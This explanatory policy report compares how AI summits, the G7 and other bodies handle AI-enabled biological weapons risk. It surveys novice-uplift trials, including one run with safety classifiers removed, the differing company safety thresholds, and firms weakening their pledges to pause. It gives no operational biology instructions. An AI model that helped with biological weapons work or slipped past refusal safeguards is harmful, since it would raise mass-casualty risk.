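# International AI summits, health bodies and dual-use biological risk: the G7, G20, OECD and WHO compared

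## How AI bears on biological risk, and what international bodies can do about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on biological risk because software that helps people understand and design living things can help them make either vaccines or weapons. Governments have taken the problem to several international forums: the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Health Organization (WHO), and meetings of members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. These forums mostly produce soft law, which consists of declarations, principles, guidance and codes that states or firms accept without a legal duty to obey. Binding limits on companies and laboratories come almost entirely from national governments and the European Union,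 whose powers mostly apply only within their own borders.

### Dual-use, biosafety and biosecurity

Research, knowledge or tools are dual-use if they have peaceful uses but could also be misused to cause harm. Steph Guerra (2026), a biologist at the American research institute RAND, gives the example of AI "co-scientists", systems that help plan and carry out laboratory tasks. They make research faster and easier to reproduce, but they could also make dangerous experiments easier for people who intend harm.

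Biosafety covers measures against accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity covers measures against theft, misuse or deliberate release of the agents and the knowledge behind them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a failure of each involving anthrax. The biosafety failure was in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Later investigations linked the outbreak to an accidental release from a military plant. The biosecurity failure was in 2001, when someone posted anthrax in letters in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. Air filters and sealed cabinets help guard against accidents, while locked freezers and checks on staff help guard against deliberate misuse.

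AI policy documents often use neither word. They speak of CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping of mass-casualty weapons.

### Two kinds of AI

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, advise people by explaining papers, suggesting experimental plans and helping to find out why an experiment failed. Those at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier models. Developers train biological AI tools on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design molecules. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA letters, generates new DNA sequences.

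*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises an expert roundtable whose participants thought that general-purpose models could lower the barriers for people who know little, while biological tools could extend what skilled people can attempt. A rule written for large chatbot companies may therefore miss the biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools that the survey examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. A developer that releases an open-source tool, or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), no longer controls who uses it.

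The line between the two kinds is getting harder to draw, because a general-purpose model can now operate specialist tools and laboratory equipment. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested over 36,000 different reaction mixtures in six rounds of experiments. According to Hindustan Times, the cost of making a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. In a separate project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a routine method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient, by OpenAI's own figures. A badly designed restriction would block this kind of benefit.

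### Where a rule could act

To turn an idea into a physical agent, someone has to gather information, settle on a design, obtain materials, build and test the agent in a laboratory, and then produce it in quantity. Success at an early stage does not guarantee success at a later one. Chan and colleagues describe predicting a structure, designing a working protein, writing a genome-length sequence, constructing a viable organism, and constructing one with hazardous properties as distinct achievements.

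A government could intervene at four points along the way.

- **The data.** Developers can leave dangerous material out of training. The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect people. A later study found that others could restore some of the missing ability, and Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving data out is not enough by itself.
- **The model.** A company can make its model refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and out, or restrict access to customers it has vetted. These controls depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers.
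- **The DNA supplier.** Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist firms. Synthesis screening means that the maker checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. At this step a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, whichever model designed it, so a check here does not depend on the good behaviour of AI developers.
- **The laboratory.** Licensing, inspection and rules on dangerous organisms are much older than modern AI. India's rules on genetic engineering and hazardous organisms, for example, date from 1989.

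Disease surveillance and emergency preparedness come after all of these, in case prevention fails. Guerra's team at RAND proposes nine measures in layers because someone could get round any one of them. The layers are difficult to put into practice internationally because no single body has authority over all four points. The WHO deals with health ministries and laboratories, the summits with AI companies, and neither regulates DNA suppliers.

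### What the evidence shows

The debate centers on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, such as the internet. A model gives no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found, even if its answer looks alarming.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with a model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

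The largest test so far of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the then-current frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

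Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models gave no measurable help on the main outcome. But nine successes are very few to reason from. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half, which would raise the 6.6% to about one person in six. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

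The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that participants with AI succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the rate of those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. This is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, since a fivefold gain lies well outside the interval, but the interval includes both a modest gain and a small loss. The size of the effect matters for policy because forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

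The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they were beginners with four hours' training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Researchers also dispute why the models helped so little. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice had stopped many participants before laboratory skill mattered. On one task, the original coding had 56 AI-assisted participants completing a computer-based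 planning step correctly. The notebooks showed that 27 of them or their fellow participants had gone on to use the wrong materials, and four more the wrong method. Only 29 people had a workable plan when they reached the bench, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and call reliance on laboratory inexperience a weak security strategy. The reanalysis makes the 2025 result a poor guide to 2026, but it does not show that newer models would have produced more successes, since people with a correct plan can still fail at the bench.

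Newer trials have not settled this, because they test written plans rather than laboratory work. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, non-experts wrote attack plans with and without a model before its release, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some AI-assisted plans earned expert-level marks for instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model already in circulation. Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material biological uplift. The sample was small and had one large outlier, so it hardly supports such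 a firm conclusion, and comparing two models reveals little about whether either helps novices more than the internet does. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

All of these trials concern advice. For biological design tools, the most striking result comes from a Stanford University and Arc Institute study that *Science* published on 6 August 2026. The researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural virus they were modelled on, and one combined parts in a way that human engineers had tried without success. Such viruses might one day treat bacterial infections that resist other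 drugs.

The study shows that AI can help design a whole working virus, though a very small one of about 5,400 DNA letters. Whether the method would work for human viruses remains unproven. The designs were close relatives of known viruses, the researchers had given their models extra training on thousands of those viruses, and about 94% of the designs failed. A virus with a new sequence is also not necessarily dangerous, because it would need other traits, such as efficient spread from host to host, to cause a large outbreak. Chan and colleagues found no published study that had used AI to design a novel human pathogen from end to end and confirmed the result by experiment.

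Developers have had to decide on safeguards while these questions remain open. The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Their inability to rule this out is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models provide such help. The ratings of newer models need the same care. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements can be true because Anthropic set the threshold itself.

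Other companies set different thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the published thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that they differ in scope and wording, and that companies often apply them through private tests that outsiders cannot check. The researchers then tried to derive a common minimum, expressed as expected harm. They could construct an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support any number. A harmonised restriction, meaning a limit that several jurisdictions apply in the same or equivalent terms, would therefore require governments to agree on a threshold that nobody yet knows how to measure.

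### From declaration to treaty

The table lists the instruments available to international bodies and governments, roughly in order of legal force from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What it does | Who must obey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Records a view that governments share | Nobody | The declarations of the AI summits |
| Principles | Set out general aims for policy or conduct | Nobody, though governments may build laws on them | The OECD's AI principles |
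| Guidance | Explains how to carry out an aim in practice | Nobody, unless a funder or regulator adopts it | The WHO's guidance on dual-use research |
| Technical standard | Specifies a product or procedure in detail | Those whom a law or contract requires to follow it | The international standard for makers of synthetic DNA |
| Reporting scheme | Asks firms or states to describe what they do, in a common format | Those who join, if the scheme is voluntary | The reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code |
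| National law | Commands or forbids, with penalties | People and firms within its reach | California's SB-53, on catastrophic risk from AI |
| Treaty | Commits states to one another | The states that join; firms only through national law | The Biological Weapons Convention |

The order is only approximate. A technical standard can be more binding than a reporting scheme once large customers require it, and European Union law, which applies across 27 countries, falls between the last two rows. Legal force is also a poor measure of effect. The Biological Weapons Convention belongs to the strongest type in the table and has banned a whole class of weapons since 1975, but it has no standing verification system, and talks on inspections collapsed in 2001.

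For that reason, each case also faces three tests. The first is whether the text mentions biological risk at all. A promise of "safe and trustworthy AI" may cover it in principle, but a government or company can keep that promise without looking at biology. A text that lists CBRN among other dangers narrowly passes.

The second test is whether there is a specific duty on an identifiable party. "Suppliers must check every order against a list of dangerous sequences" passes, while "States should consider the risks" fails because nobody could say what would breach it.

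The third is whether anyone checks compliance. A company's published account of its own conduct provides some accountability, since journalists and rivals can compare it with what the company does. An outside inspector with access to the model, the order records or the laboratory provides much more, and a penalty for failing the inspection adds still more.

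## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are meetings of governments, AI companies and researchers. There have been four so far, each with a different host country. The governments' joint text from the second summit was more precise about biological risk than the one from the first, and the later texts omitted the subject.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Biological risk in the text | Main request or plan |
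|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Biotechnology, as an area of special concern | Developers should be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China | Chemical and biological weapons | Ministers would work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit |
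| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | None | Wider access to AI, and studies of its effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, including the United States, Britain and China | None | Voluntary platforms and principles |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

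In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published, the signatories were "especially concerned" by risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". This is the declaration's only reference to biology, and the signatories did not specify whether "biotechnology" meant, for example, weapons, laboratory accidents or gene editing in general.

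Their definition of the AI frontier may matter more. Besides general-purpose models, it included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", if that AI matched the most advanced models of the day. A powerful biological AI tool fits that description. The companies that made promises in Seoul six months later used a narrower definition that excludes such tools.

The declaration created no binding obligations. Governments encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They also agreed to build policies across their countries, while accepting that these might differ with national circumstances and law. Britain, as host, produced more concrete results. Its government told Parliament that it had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, pressed leading companies to publish their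 safety policies, and arranged a scientific report on frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers were far more specific, recognising that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors in "advancing the development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological ...". They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Biological Weapons Convention and with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. No other main summit text mentions biological weapons.

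China took part in the Seoul discussions, but the UK government's press release from the last day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not list it as a signatory. The list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley Park, and includes Mexico and New Zealand, which had not.

According to the press release, the countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' wording was more cautious. They planned to work with companies and academics to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Politics may not be the only reason, since Anterola and colleagues still could not find enough evidence on biology in 2026 to support a numerical threshold.

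### Paris and New Delhi

Participants from over 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris. According to the Canadian government's copy of their statement, their priorities included narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, improving working life and making AI environmentally sustainable. They mentioned safety in phrases such as "safe, secure and trustworthy" and in a short paragraph praising the two earlier summits. The only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to the integrity of information. They also backed plans for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI.

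Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework* reported that the United States and Britain had declined to sign, and that the British government cited the "national interest". Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier.

Biosecurity specialists met alongside the Paris summit. RAND held an event with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI also convenes the AIxBio Global Forum, a group of AI and biosecurity specialists from several countries. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based organisation that promotes synthesis screening, held its own event. These groups can supply expertise but cannot commit governments to anything, and the statement that governments endorsed does not mention biosecurity.

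The Indian government organised the New Delhi text around seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the version on Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, titled *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Under "Secure & Trusted AI", the theme closest to safety, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a new Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

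Neither the final declaration nor a revised draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), mentions biology, so the subject was not removed in last-minute bargaining. Two of the declaration's themes nonetheless bear on biosecurity. Governments called for fewer barriers to AI research infrastructure, and they spoke well of open-source applications "where appropriate". Both aims could help laboratories in poorer countries, but the declaration does not warn about dual-use science.

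The number of endorsers grew after the closing announcement. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), a Press Trust of India report from the same day, gave a combined total of 88, including the United States, Britain, China and France. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), last updated on 26 February, reported 89 countries and the EU. By the second half of March, New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, counted 91 countries and international organisations.

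### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 firms accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first 16 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

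The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out the steps a company agrees to take. The company first assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explains with examples how it chose them. It then describes the safeguards that will keep a model below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

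Under further paragraphs, companies would keep improving their methods and give named people the responsibility and resources to carry out the policy. They would publish what they had done, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. By the Paris summit, each company was to publish a safety framework setting all this out.

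Several features weaken the promise to stop. Each company chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but the text gives no outside body the power to declare a breach. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

The text does not mention biology. It refers to "severe risks" and leaves each firm to decide which ones, although thresholds should align with international agreements that the firm's home government has joined. For most firms, these would include the Biological Weapons Convention. The companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose AI only, so the text does not cover protein-design models. G42, an Emirati signatory, went further in its own framework by acknowledging that it needed to develop measures for biological design tools.

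### How the promises have held

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing that qualified. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

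The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also points out that the failure is not specifically Chinese. Some of the failure has lasted well beyond the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and in July 2026 it was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, to publish full frameworks.

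Eleven of the twelve published frameworks cover biological risk in some form. The exception, from the Canadian firm Cohere, concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and all nine have one that covers biology. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories have therefore stated the point at which a model's help with biological weapons would require stronger safeguards.

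Those thresholds, as METR recorded them in December 2025, measure different things:

- OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Amazon asked whether a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, with help beyond other publicly available research and tools.
- Google DeepMind asked whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
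- xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This measures how often a model refuses, and reveals little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals.

The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's, because OpenAI counts all the help that AI has added since 2021, while Amazon compares a model with whatever is public at the time. If that includes other companies' models, each capable model a rival releases makes the next one look less dangerous.

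In an outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. They acknowledged that this may be natural in such a young field, but found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. Companies also had a mixed record on an earlier round of voluntary promises. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which they did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. For biological risk, protecting weights matters more than watermarking, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls.

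The promise to stop deployment and development has fared worst. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six companies' frameworks include both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Anthropic had gone furthest, pledging in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi Declaration was announced (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause in favour of more flexible responses. One executive justified the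 change by saying it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has some merit for biology. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least guarded model on the market, so one company's pause does little if its rivals continue. But that is a reason for companies to make the same promise together, and twenty of them had done so in Seoul. A pledge that lapses when a competitor moves ahead is also weakest during a race, when companies are most tempted to relax their precautions. Anthropic did publish its reasons, as the Seoul text requires of a company that changes its approach. The change is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model if its risks cannot be kept below the threshold.

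By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had included both halves of the Seoul promise. The index does not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a collective slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. The companies have not specified what would trigger such a pause or who would decide.

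The Seoul summit helped to spread the safety framework, although governments did not invent it, since Anthropic's policy predates every summit. More than half of the frameworks that companies had published or announced by late 2025 dated from that year, as one would expect if the Paris deadline had some effect. Legislators then borrowed the idea. California's SB-53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, so the state can penalise a company for ignoring its own document, which no summit could do.

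### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, has become the summits' most lasting product. An interim version appeared before Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, before Paris. Two shorter updates followed later that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was published in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

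Independent experts write the report, with advice from a panel that includes government representatives. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The report is meant to bring the scientific evidence together for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) notes. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document, but it also means that a government can welcome the report without doing anything.

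The 2026 edition shows that biological weapons have become central to companies' safety planning. Most frameworks concentrate on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. But they differ in how they define risk levels, how often companies test their models and how much margin companies leave between a test result and the threshold. As a final remedy, some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights and others only for pausing development. A government that wanted to turn the frameworks into a common rule would have to settle each of these points, which the report leaves to governments.

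### Drift, or a wider table

Critics often say the summits drifted from safety towards investment and development. On biological risk, the declarations support the claim that they drifted from safety. Governments first expressed a general concern about biotechnology, then a specific one about weapons, and then left the subject out of two successive declarations. The summits' names also changed, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit and then AI Impact Summit.

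The Paris and New Delhi texts deal mainly with access to AI, skills, jobs, energy and scientific cooperation, so "investment" is a less accurate description of the summits' new focus. These subjects were not new. The Bletchley signatories had written about helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the Seoul ministers gave innovation and inclusivity a section each alongside safety. The later texts dropped the passage on severe risks that had accompanied these subjects. The technical work continued in the scientific report and in company frameworks, so what changed was what governments were prepared to state jointly.

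Defenders of the later summits can point out that three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration as signed at Bletchley Park, and that the New Delhi endorsers included both the United States and China. Broad participation helps biosecurity because a restriction on models or DNA orders is easier to evade when suppliers in other countries do not apply it.

Yet the joint American and Chinese endorsement restored the position of 2023, when both countries signed a text that did mention biotechnology. There is also little sign that developing countries object to the subject, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Seoul statement with its passage on biological weapons. China's absence from that statement might suggest that precise language deters signatories, but a single case is weak evidence, and China may have had other reasons. The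 wider membership would help biosecurity if governments used it to agree on something about biology, but so far they have used it to agree on other things.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. By then, the shared thresholds that ministers hoped to have ready for the Paris summit would be two years late.

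## The G7: the Hiroshima code of conduct and the Global Partnership

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year with the European Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Members take turns chairing it for a calendar year. Canada held the chair in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The chair sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and provides the staff.

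The G7 can agree quickly because it is a small group of allies without formal procedures. Its leaders asked for work on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and by 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, the group had published a code of conduct for developers. Follow-up is slower because it depends on the next chair's interests. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 summit in Canada, two in total over the next four years, six at Hiroshima and 25 in Italy in 2024. The focus also shifts. In 2018, 21 of the 24 commitments dealt with risks. When Canada hosted again in 2025, at Kananaskis, leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity with 47 commitments, eight of which acknowledged any risk. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) notes that the 2025 discussions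 mostly left out the governance of leading AI models.

Two strands of G7 work bear on biological risk. Digital ministers oversee the Hiroshima code of conduct, while foreign ministries oversee the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which funds practical work to that end. This partnership is easy to confuse with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body that France and Canada promoted through the G7 and that is now based at the OECD.

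### The Hiroshima code

The code contains eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the first, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing by their own staff and independent outsiders. Among the risks they should consider, the G7 lists the ways advanced AI might "lower barriers to entry" for people seeking CBRN weapons, including non-state actors. Under other actions, developers should protect model weights from theft and direct AI towards problems such as global health.

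The code mentions biological weapons, unlike the promises that companies made in Seoul seven months later. But it has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds, and it lets each developer decide which measures are "appropriate". A company that ran one brief test for biological risk could claim to have followed the code.

The G7 governments endorsed the code, which has no signatories, and governments outside the group can support the process through a Friends Group that Japan started in 2024. A company takes part by publishing an account of its practices through the OECD's reporting scheme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did so in the first round, in 2025. Publishing a report shows that a company is willing to answer questions, but the code gives no outside body the power to check the answers or penalise a company that does not do what it reported.

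### The Global Partnership

The G7's work on weapons is two decades older. The G8, as the group was called while Russia belonged to it, founded the Global Partnership at its 2002 summit in Kananaskis. At first, the partnership worked largely to secure or destroy weapons and materials left over from the Soviet Union. It now has about 30 members, including the G7 countries, the EU, Kazakhstan, Mexico, the Philippines, South Korea and Ukraine. Each member chooses and finances its own projects rather than paying into a common fund. Members meet in working groups to match donors with countries that need help.

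The biological security working group covers projects such as securing laboratories and collections of dangerous organisms, training staff, improving disease surveillance and helping governments draft biosecurity laws. Much of its recent work has been in Africa. These projects put no obligation on AI developers or DNA suppliers, but unlike a declaration, they can give a country locked storage and trained inspectors.

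The clearest sign that this strand has taken up AI is an August 2025 statement by the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025), the senior officials responsible for stopping the spread of weapons. They named AI and biotechnology, along with drones, quantum computing and robotics, as technologies that offer great opportunities but also pose security threats. They promised to reduce these threats partly through "threat-reduction programming under the Global Partnership", and to carry out existing commitments on biosafety and biosecurity through expert work in "high-priority areas".

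The directors did not specify those areas or mention synthetic DNA or its screening. They discussed the dangers of AI in relation to weapons in general, including conventional ones, but did not describe how it might help someone make a biological weapon. The statement therefore allows the Global Partnership to work on AI and biology but does not describe a project.

The directors reaffirmed that G7 countries would coordinate export controls on technologies and research with possible military uses. Governments enforce these controls through national law, so a company can be penalized for breaking them but not for ignoring the Hiroshima code.

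### Whether the two strands have met

The people who work on AI have begun to describe the same danger as the people who work on weapons. In 2024, G7 leaders affirmed their commitment to responsible innovation in biotechnology, "including its convergence with AI", but did not mention weapons. At a meeting in Paris in May 2026, the G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) recognised that malicious people might misuse AI in "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities".

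The ministers' response was much less specific than their warning. They called for a "pro-innovation approach", for governments to understand advanced AI, and for technology that builds resilience. They commended a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting scheme. They also planned to begin discussions with the OECD and an international network of AI testing bodies on making risk assessments easier to compare. Easier comparison could matter for biology, since companies measure biological risk against different thresholds, but the ministers did not single out biological tests.

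They described their work as building on G7 groups for health and employment, and said a cyber group had informed their discussions on AI. They did not mention the non-proliferation directors or the weapons partnership, and the directors had not mentioned the Hiroshima Process the year before. The G7's work on AI and its work on non-proliferation now share a concern, but neither statement assigns a joint task.

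Joint work would be fairly easy to design. Specialists from the Global Partnership could review what companies report about CBRN risk under the Hiroshima code and advise on whether the companies' tests are sound. Members could also pay for synthesis screening in countries whose DNA suppliers cannot afford it, much as they already pay to secure laboratories.

The May declaration also shows how the G7's aims can conflict. The ministers devoted a long passage to the benefits of "AI openness" and endorsed a shared vocabulary for different degrees of it. They accepted that openness might bring risks but did not connect this with their warning about biological misuse a few paragraphs earlier, even though developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it.

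### The Évian summit

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and adopted nine statements, which Macron (2026) listed in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. The statements covered geopolitics, cancer, an Ebola outbreak, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of children online. None was devoted to AI, although at least two mentioned it.

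In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, including those for the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share information and identify good practice, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more. The statement does not mention biological misuse or assign any tasks to health or weapons officials. The G7's statement on children dealt with the risks of chatbots and AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026).

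The leaders did address biological danger in the form of Ebola. In their call for a coordinated response, they committed more than €1 billion in emergency aid, according to Macron. Governments that can find that much for an outbreak already under way might also find a much smaller sum to prevent a deliberate one, but the leaders' instructions on AI in the growth statement did not include funding for prevention.

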